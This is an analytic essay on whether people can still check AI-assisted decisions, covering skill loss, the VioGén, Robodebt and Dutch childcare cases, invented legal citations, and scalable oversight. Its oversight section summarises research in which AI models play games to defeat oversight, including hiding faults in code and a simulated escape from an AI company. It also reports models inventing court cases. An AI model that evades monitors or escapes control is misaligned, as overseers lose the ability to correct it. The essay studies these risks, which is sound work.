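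Other studies suggest the same. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done equally well on the earlier test, but they chose how to use the AI, so another difference between them could explain the result. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was gone.

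Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and found similar differences. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86% on the quiz. Four who delegated everything averaged 39%. The lowest scores, 24% on average, came from four who kept asking the AI to fix or verify their code. The groups are too small for the percentages to mean much by themselves, but it is striking that the people who learned least had handed over the checking.

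Only the school trial compared different kinds of AI help, so it is the best evidence that the design of the help matters. Together, the studies suggest that AI harms people's skills least when they still have to do the reasoning and then find out whether they were right. People who review finished drafts often do neither. For example, a referee in Nevada who signs an AI's ruling starts from a complete answer and may never hear about a mistake unless someone appeals.

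### Where will future reviewers come from?

People usually learn to judge work by first doing it badly, in junior jobs that consist largely of tasks AI now does well. If those jobs disappear, or if juniors keep them but AI does the work, then in ten years too few people may have the skill to review AI's work.

There is little data on whether this is happening. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that existing records mostly show people using skills they already have, and show much less about whether the next generation is acquiring them. The paper does not treat current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale. Employment figures alone could not settle the question, because a fall in junior hiring would show that fewer people were entering a profession, but not how much those who did enter were learning.

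The largest set of training records comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that does not enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for a style of practice it associates with AI use. Users who showed more of this style improved more slowly, but there was no such slowdown among those who also appeared on the rosters of two elite competitions. The study's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to supplement their practice and screen out those who use it to replace practice. If so, a profession with strict entry exams might still get capable reviewers, though perhaps fewer of them. But these are correlations, and the elite group may just be people who would have improved under any conditions.

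Most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought they learned less deeply with AI, and one said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced". In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about architecture and business rules. This may be a better use of senior developers' time, but it also gives them fewer chances to discover what a junior has misunderstood.

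Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, an AI conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The conference began requiring authors to review, and its list of reviewers more than doubled. The requirement did not cover area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Their number grew by only 31.9%, so their average load rose from 11.6 submissions each to 14.1. This shows that an institution can add reviewers much faster than it adds people to judge their reviews, although one year's figures from one conference can't show a loss of skill.

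Employers may also have little reason to train replacements. Gan and Gan use invented numbers to model an organization that relies on an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff's own checking skills in practice. While the checker works, the organization catches 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the worst. But with the best checker, it pays for no routine practice, and its staff catch only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75% at the organization with the worst checker. The managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs more than it saves them.

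In the model, the gap narrows to six percentage points within ten periods, because the organization starts rebuilding at once. How bad those periods are depends on how long training takes. Suppose an office loses 10% of its checking skill each year and new training takes four years to have any effect. Its existing skill, S, then has to survive three years of losses and still meet the required level, which Gan and Gan set at 1:

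S × 0.9³ ≥ 1.

The office therefore needs S to be at least 1.37. If it waits to start training until it has only just enough skill, it will fall short the following year and have no new reviewers for three years after that.

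## Who notices when judgment handed to a machine goes wrong?

An office whose reviewers are losing their skill may be among the last to find out, because it sees only the errors they catch (V × p × d). That number falls when reviewers miss more errors, but it also falls when the software improves.

Suppose an office signs 10,000 AI-drafted rulings a year, and its reviewers correct 400 errors in the first year and 200 in the third. There are at least two possible explanations for the drop.

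| | Error probability (p) | Detection rate (d) | Errors corrected | Errors undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5% | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| Third year, if the software improved | 2.5% | 80% | 200 | 50 |
| Third year, if the checking got worse | 5% | 40% | 200 | 300 |

The manager sees 200 corrections either way, although six times as many errors escape in the bottom row as in the middle one.

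To tell the two apart, the office needs someone who finds errors independently of its reviewers. Suppose an auditor rechecks a random sample of the original drafts and finds 50 errors, of which the reviewers had corrected 20. The detection rate is then about 20/50, or 40%, so the checking got worse. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark the fish they catch, then count how many in the next catch are marked. The estimated detection rate will be too high if the auditor and the reviewers tend to overlook the same errors, because errors that both miss are not counted.

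Without an audit like this, the office has to rely on appeals and complaints, which are a biased sample of its errors. A claimant who wrongly loses a benefit has a reason to appeal, but one who wrongly receives it will probably keep quiet.

### VioGén and the 95% figure

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to assess how likely she is to be attacked again. An officer records which of 35 risk indicators are present. The software adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much police protection she gets.

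Spanish police officers reportedly keep the risk level assigned by the VioGén system in 95% of cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), attributes this figure to an external audit. But that audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), took the figure from a 2014 study rather than measuring it. Officials gave the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation, but they may have been repeating the old one.

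As EDPS notes, such high agreement may mean that officers trust a good tool or that they have stopped judging for themselves. Eticas favours the second reading, arguing that officers are delegating their agency to the system. The figure is consistent with both readings. For every 1,000 women, officers change 50 risk levels. If the software got exactly those 50 wrong, the officers caught every error. If it got 250 wrong, they missed at least four in five. The agreement rate limits how many errors the officers can have corrected, but we can't tell from it how many the software made.

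A low rate of changes can have causes other than inattention. Poland's employment service once used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and its advisers had the authority to change the result. EDPS describes advisers with too much work and too little guidance, and some local managers who discouraged or forbade changes. An adviser in that position may notice an error and not correct it.

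In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the victims had been at one of the two lowest risk levels. About 87% of active cases in 2021 were at those levels. If that share is roughly right for the whole period, women at higher levels were about five times as likely to be killed as women at the two lowest, so the score does help identify women at greater risk. Still, more than half of these victims were in the groups that get the least protection.

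Even these outcomes don't give us the detection rate. A low score is only a probability, so one killing doesn't prove that the score was wrong or that an attentive officer would have raised it. Police protection also complicates the comparison, because it may prevent an attack that the software predicted. Official figures on repeat violence, about 14% for women rated low risk, include only what women report.

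The women have information that the software lacks, but they can't contest a score they have never seen. Eticas and a survivors' foundation interviewed 31 women who had gone through the system, and 35% said nobody had told them their risk level. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, which some had answered in shock right after an attack.

Overload may have made matters worse. Eticas cites a report that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic added to their work, but had no data to test this.

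Courts and journalists supplied some of the missing scrutiny. In 2020 Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry responsible for inadequate protection of a woman whom the software had rated at low risk. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), officers had recorded an even lower level without making further inquiries. This case counts against the view that more human discretion is the answer, since the officers departed from the software's score and made the assessment worse. It also seems to conflict with Eticas's statement that officers can raise a level but not lower it, though that rule may have come later.

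Eticas first asked the ministry for information in 2018 and offered a free, confidential audit. That audit never took place, so the auditors had to work from public records and interviews. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, after questions about its effectiveness. The system had been running for more than 17 years by then.

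### Robodebt

Australia's government got a much stronger warning about Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later reconstructed what happened. Its overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the income claimants had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

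Robodebt removed most of this work. The department asked claimants to explain discrepancies online, and if they didn't, its software spread the income reported by the employer evenly over the period the employer had given. Suppose a claimant earns $26,000 between January and June, then is out of work from July to December and correctly declares no income. The software would average her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, treat her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight she spent on benefits, and calculate that she owed money.

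By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Staff were still formally responsible for validating debts, according to EDPS, but many processed them without a proper review because managers set targets for volume.

The department created this overload by deciding to automate its judgment, because automation made possible more reviews than anyone could check. Ministers wanted the savings, so the department planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years, about 14 times as many per year as officers had done by hand.

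In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging income might not comply with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was necessary.

The full launch was in September 2016, and by December newspapers and social media were full of stories of people with plainly wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service had also written to the minister explaining why averaging produced them. These people could check the debts independently because they knew when they had worked, but errors were hard to prove. Some notices concerned income from five years earlier, and the department's own website had told claimants to keep payslips for six months.

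The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal but left the question out of an April 2017 report. The Ombudsman instead concluded that the debts the system raised were accurate, given the information available. Ministers then cited the report against their critics, so the failed review protected the scheme more than having no outside review would have.

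Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that averaging income could not prove a debt. The department followed their orders in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants had little chance of learning about them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant decisions in future.

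Two lawsuits in the Federal Court finally forced the department to address whether averaging was lawful. In one, it recalculated the claimant's debt to zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaged income alone. It later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.75 billion in debts.

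The practice ended about five years after the lawyers' first warning and almost three years after the public alarm. People noticed the error quickly, but those with the power to stop it took years to act.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance, and from 2013 it used a model that learned from past applications to pick out suspicious ones, which officials then checked by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials couldn't see what a risk score was based on. An official who knows only that the software flagged a family can't assess the grounds for the flag, and has strong reason to look for a mistake in the application.

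The authority also had a financial reason to find mistakes. It had received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recover the sum every year by reducing incorrect payments.

Much of the harm came from rules that people made and applied. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their own share of the costs, the authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance, sometimes around €30,000. Officials called this the "all or nothing" approach. A special fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents before anyone had investigated them individually. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, reports in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) that the team assumed 80% of the parents were guilty.

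Treating the affair mainly as a failure of AI is therefore misleading. The parliamentary inquiry did not examine risk profiles, so its report doesn't show how many families were harmed because the model had selected them. The Dutch data protection authority, which did examine the model, found its use of nationality discriminatory.

As in Australia, some insiders saw the problem early. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs told their minister in August 2013 that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents misled by a childcare provider. Parents began writing to the minister that December. The National Ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017, but a new state secretary believed the case it described was isolated. The tax authority's chief legal adviser wrote a memo that year about serious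 problems in the system, but parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020.

The courts were slower still. Some parents won in lower courts, but the authority appealed, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the "all or nothing" approach. It reversed itself on 23 October 2019, after sustained pressure from parents' lawyers, journalists and members of parliament. That was more than six years after the first warning from officials and two after the Ombudsman's report. The government resigned in January 2021.

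The inquiry also looked at the 25,000 to 35,000 cases from 2012 to 2019 in which the authority had accused parents of malice or gross negligence. The accusation was unjustified in 94% of them, often because nobody had recorded a proper reason for it. The authority could have found this out years earlier with a minimal audit of its own files.

### Would the same alarms work for today's AI?

Robodebt used a simple averaging calculation that went wrong in the same way for everyone whose income varied. Once critics understood it, they could explain the error in a sentence. A court could reject the method, and the government could find everyone affected in its records. An AI that drafts rulings, however, may invent a resignation in one case and overlook a document in the next. Each claimant then has a different complaint, and a judge who corrects one ruling does not fix the errors in others.

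Scattered errors also attract less attention. Robodebt sent so many bad notices at once that journalists were almost certain to notice. If an office wrongly refuses 1% of its claimants for unrelated reasons, those people may never find each other. Dutch officials saw only isolated cases even when hundreds of families had the same problem.

In one respect, today's AI should make errors easier to notice. Nobody could work out from a Robodebt notice how the department had calculated the debt, whereas an AI-drafted ruling normally gives reasons in ordinary language. A claimant who reads in a ruling that she resigned from her job knows at once whether that is true. She loses this advantage if she never sees the AI's work, as when an official reads an AI summary before writing the decision.

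The obstacles to ending both practices had little to do with the technology. An agency can withhold legal advice, settle the one lawsuit that threatens it, or treat each defeat as an exception, whether its software averages numbers or writes prose. I expect these obstacles to be almost the same when agencies use language models.

### Invented cases in court

Language models sometimes make up legal cases, with names and quotations. For several years, courts have received filings from lawyers who cited such cases without looking them up.

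In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit, a passenger's lawyers submitted a brief in March 2023 that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the cases, and the judge eventually imposed a $5,000 penalty. This check was close to ideal because the other side had a strong motive to find fault, knew where to look, and could establish in minutes that a case didn't exist.

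Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings, which had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. The database can't show how often courts and opponents catch invented citations, because it includes only the ones somebody caught. A growing count could mean that lawyers are making more of these errors or that judges have learned to look for them. Society has the same problem as the office with 200 corrections.

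The check can fail when the court is busy or the other side is weak. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order, prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. A quick search would have exposed the error, but no one acted on it until the wife appealed. The appeals court threw out the order in 2025.

Judges' staff have made the same mistake. Two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Both later told the Senate that people in their chambers had used AI to help draft the rulings. The lawyers caught the errors quickly, but the judges were supposed to be checking the lawyers' work.

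Invented cases are the easiest legal errors to detect. If a brief cites a real case but misstates the ruling, someone has to read the decision and know enough law to see the problem. Courts could become very good at catching invented cases while misstated rulings pass unnoticed.

### Can the outsiders keep up?

Outside checkers have limited time too, and AI can add to their work. The EDPS, which wrote the brief on oversight, received 555 complaints in 2024 and 2,725 in 2025. Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* links the rise to the growing use of automated and AI-based tools. Most of the complaints are inadmissible, but someone still has to read them to find that out. Britain's asylum appeals system already had a record backlog before AI summaries could have had much effect on it.

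Whether an overloaded outsider can still catch an error depends a lot on the kind of error. If 1% of an agency's decisions contain a mistake, an auditor who examines a random sample of n decisions will come across at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of an agency's decisions are wrong, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. That chance is almost the same whether the agency issued ten thousand decisions or a million, so a small auditor can detect that a large system makes mistakes, provided the auditor can recognise them. Finding a few may be enough to fix them all if they share a cause, as they did in Robodebt. Otherwise, an agency that issues a million decisions has 10,000 separate mistakes to find, and the work grows with the number of decisions.

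Individual victims usually need help to bring even one case. The Australian commission recommended that the government take account of the public role of legal aid services when it next considered their funding. A second Dutch inquiry called for wider access to legal aid and a budget of €100 million for the privacy regulator, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

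The same inquiry criticised the Dutch press for repeating exaggerated stories in 2013 about Bulgarian gangs defrauding the benefits system. Those stories helped bring about the crackdown that journalists later exposed. Outside scrutiny can therefore make an institution's practices worse, and this is more likely when newsrooms have little time to check their stories.

Outsiders who use the same AI as the institution may also lose some of their independence. A lawyer who asks a model to find flaws in a ruling it helped write might get a useful answer, but the model might also repeat the original mistake. The Georgia wife and the Robodebt claimants were effective because what they knew did not come from the system they were challenging.

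### Do institutions adapt?

Scholars disagree about what delegating judgment to AI will do to society. Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, take one of the darkest views in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). They argue that courts, universities and the press can correct themselves because the people in them build expertise, argue with each other and take responsibility for decisions. They say AI erodes that expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from each other. On this view, even accurate AI would do this damage, because institutions would lose the disagreements that reveal their mistakes.

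Robodebt is evidence both for and against relying on people to notice errors. The department had plenty of human experts, but its hierarchy suppressed what they knew, so keeping people involved is not enough. Yet every early warning came from someone whose job required them to form their own view, including the lawyers in 2014 and the tribunal members later. Had they been approving AI drafts that treated income averaging as settled practice, they might never have raised some of those warnings. Nobody has tested this, and an AI asked to review the scheme's legality might equally have objected at once.

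In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues are concerned less with whether people notice what is going wrong than with whether they have the leverage to change it. They argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's labour, taxes and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces those contributions, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI seizes power.

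The three years of Robodebt after December 2016 look a little like that. Yet the welfare claimants, a group that has never had much economic leverage, won because courts had to hear them and the government accepted that it had to obey the law. This is evidence that legal rights can protect people whose labour an institution doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the rights worked because people staffed the courts and voters still mattered to the government. Both conditions held in Australia, so we can't learn from this case what would happen without them.

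Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to cope better. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because organisations had to change how they worked. They argue that building and adopting AI products takes longer than improving AI methods, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that this delay gives society time to respond. They add that people can control AI in many ways besides approving each output, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

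They don't assume that every deployment goes well. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The example supports their argument that real-world use reveals weaknesses that tests do not, but it also shows that patients can be exposed to those weaknesses before anyone finds them.

Some of the evidence fits their timetable. Nevada delayed its appeals software because it wasn't accurate enough. But conference reviewers started using AI within a few years, often against the rules, and no organisation had to redesign anything first. Adoption seems to be faster when individuals can start on their own than when an institution has to approve it.

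The Venice Commission (2021) concluded that the failures in the Dutch affair were serious and systemic but that the rule of law did "eventually" work, a view Narayanan and Kapoor could endorse. But the correction was slow, as it was with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which went from a proposal to ministers in February 2015 to 20,000 notices a week in about 19 months and took another 38 months to stop. An institution that takes twice as long to correct a mistake as to make it can still recover from a single bad scheme, but it would fall further behind if it launched a new one every year.

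## Can AI systems do the checking instead?

An overloaded institution can't easily hire more people who can judge its work, but it can buy more AI as volume grows. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the company's automated checker did far better than the human testers. If AI could check AI that well everywhere, it might not matter much that human reviewers are tired or out of practice.

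Someone still has to know whether the AI checker is right. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. They also use the term for proposed methods of letting weaker judges, often people helped by AI, evaluate the work of stronger AI systems.

### Debate and critique

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner.

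Suppose an AI has drafted a ruling that a Nevada claimant resigned, and the referee has no time to replay the two-hour hearing. One AI defends the draft. Another argues that the employer laid her off, and that her manager admits this at a specific minute of the recording. The first replies that the manager was talking about someone else. The referee plays that minute and decides. If the method works, the debaters have reduced two hours of evidence to one point that a person can check. Developers can also train AI on the verdicts by rewarding the winning debater, which encourages honest argument as long as judges usually decide correctly.

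A simpler method is critique, in which one AI does the work, another lists its flaws, and a person checks each one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier research in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code. The critics sometimes reported flaws that weren't there, which wastes a reviewer's time. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

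Both methods rest on assumptions about the judge and the checker.

| Assumption | Does overload threaten it? | Does skill loss threaten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an answer is easier than producing it | Not directly, though an easier task still takes time | Yes, because a plausible wrong answer is hard to judge without knowing the subject |
| The judge has enough skill and keeps it | Over time, if nobody has hours to spare for practice | Directly |
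| The judge spends the time | Directly | Partly, because less skilled judges need longer |
| True arguments have an advantage | Yes, if the judge has no time to look up the evidence | Yes, if the judge can't follow the evidence |
| The checker's errors differ from those of the system it checks | Partly, if a hurried office uses one model for both jobs | Not between two AI systems, but the office loses a human checker whose errors might differ |

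Debate and critique therefore let an institution check more with the capacity it has, but they don't remove the need for that capacity. The referee in the example still has to play the recording and know what counts as a resignation under Nevada law.

Mathematical work on debate often leaves out the possibility that the human judge makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier proofs treat human judgments as defining what is correct. Its own guarantees depend on how often a properly done check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. If those rates are 10% and 5%, at most about 15% of false claims get through. If lost practice raises the person's error rate to 40%, the limit rises to 50%.

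### Do debates help judges find the truth?

In many early experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, so debate helped partly by giving the judge quotations from it. Elasky and colleagues explain that debate's advantage tended to shrink when judges could see all the evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people judged subjects they knew little about. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. A judge chose a claim, read one debate and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

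Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one claim, whether or not it was true, a setup researchers call consultancy. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but judges were still wrong about two times in five, where guessing would make them wrong half the time. The debate group also started lower than the other groups, which all began at 50% or slightly above, so part of its rise may be a drift back toward the average. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80. With groups that small, chance could explain the nine-point gap in their final accuracy.

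When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges' votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the case did not improve accuracy further. But a vote needs several reviewers per case, and an overloaded office already has too few. It might do better to act only on confident judgments, since judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, however, so most cases would still need further review.

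The results were less consistent when AI models judged the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges did better than people in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judging debates about controversial factual claims were right 70.1% of the time and AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time. It therefore seems too early to say whether people or AI make better judges.

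### When the AI is usually right

In the consultancy condition, the adviser argued for the false claim half the time. An office that buys AI faces a different problem, because the AI gives its best answer and is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can spot such an AI's mistakes.

In the larger study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. For each question, they saw its answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

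People with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. So after roughly 16 hours of research each, people were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even though some of them were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what people already believe.

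Ten other people worked without any AI and scored 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. A group of ten is too small to show that the AI lowered anyone's score, but these numbers give little evidence that it helped. The model dates from 2023, and experts thought only about 40% of the points on its lists would have led a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better critic might have produced a better result.

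A smaller finding favours debate. In the other study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question an older chatbot, and some first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides did not significantly raise overall accuracy, but it did help when the chatbot's own answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If it is replicated, it matters more than the overall result, because the purpose of checking is to catch wrong answers.

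### Can a weaker AI judge a stronger one?

Elasky and colleagues tested critique with AI judges on programming and logic problems. One model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models they tried, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a busy judge may need to read only one critique.

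In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge verified far less of the solution once a critic had commented on it, summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Complacency about a second checker is therefore possible even when no human is involved, but this explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

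Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. The games were debate, the party game Mafia, a game about hiding faults in computer code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where the weaker side wins with probability

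1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

If two sides are 400 points apart in a particular game, the weaker side wins about one time in 11. General ability does not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the researchers estimated the relationship between the two separately for each game.

They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which oversaw a stronger one still. Each step is easier than a single large jump, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. With the best number of steps and a 400-point gap in general capability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game.

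These figures depend heavily on the games. Pretending to escape in a story isn't the same as escaping, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a programmer. The debate result may even be too optimistic. Better judges won more often, while better debaters did not, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions never got harder, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

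### The judge's workload and skill

Carro and colleagues gave each judge a single debate. Recchia's freelancers worked over several weeks, with about 20 minutes for each question. The judges in the other two experiments were AI models. None of the four experiments tested different workloads for human judges or tracked a judge's skill over the years, so they can't show whether debate would still help a referee who is on the fortieth case of the day, or one who hasn't decided a case unaided for years.

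The debates in Carro's experiment were also short, with three turns of at most 100 words per side, so a judge could read one in about two and a half minutes. A quick review in Nevada might take three minutes, so reading even a debate this short would leave almost no time to look up a disputed fact. A judge who can't look anything up has to decide which side sounds more convincing, and true arguments may then lose their advantage.

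To find out, researchers could give some judges five debates a day and others fifty, and compare how many false claims each group accepted. A study of whether judges lose skill would take longer, because they would have to stop doing the underlying work for months before researchers retested them.

### How much does a second checker add?

An institution might try to make up for weak human review by adding more AI checkers. These checkers help less if they all miss the same errors.

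Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of the errors in a set of drafts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If there are 1,000 errors and each checker misses 20%, the first leaves 200 for the second to find.

| Overlap between the misses | ρ | Share of the remaining 200 that the second checker misses | Errors left |
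|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 20% | 40 |
| Partly shared | 0.375 | 50% | 100 |
| Identical | 1 | 100% | 200 |

Three more independent checkers would reduce the 40 errors to fewer than one. But if every available model overlooks the same 100 errors, at least 100 will remain however many models do the checking.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

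The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the ρ in the formula and doesn't measure how often a second model catches what the first one missed. Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring that when they use one model to grade another. The grader tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

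Some pairs of models make the same mistakes much more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. An institution could therefore benefit a good deal from testing several checkers on its own cases and choosing one whose mistakes differ from those of the model it checks.

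Some shared errors may be mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer. The models could share a blind spot, but an error in the answer key would also explain the result.

A mediocre human reviewer may be worth keeping for the same reason. Someone who catches 40% of errors, independently of the AI checker, would find 80 of the 200 it missed, while a second copy of the same AI might find none. But that independence is easy to lose, because a reviewer who reads the AI's verdict before the draft may start missing the errors that the AI missed.

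### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics and some kinds of software, formal proof checkers avoid most of these problems. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program checks each step. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is or whether the AI that wrote it was guessing. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again.

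This has already allowed AI to produce far more reasoning than people could review. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Claude's proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

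A person can trust the result without reading those 13 million lines, but has to confirm that the statement in Lean is Fermat's Last Theorem. This takes little time because the theorem is short and uses familiar ideas. The reviewer time per output, L, hardly depends on the length of the proof. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that checking must fall behind as AI does more. A mathematician who could no longer follow the proof could still know that the theorem is true.

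Software is harder because someone has to decide what to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, and Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts it at a billion. Either is too long for people to check by reading.

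The guarantees are narrow despite the size of the proofs. They cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that for inputs under 64 MB, the program will finish without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs also assume a simplified model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip, a type that most phones and servers don't use. The guarantees are still valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. But they don't cover whether the output is correct, so a library that turned every photograph black without crashing would pass.

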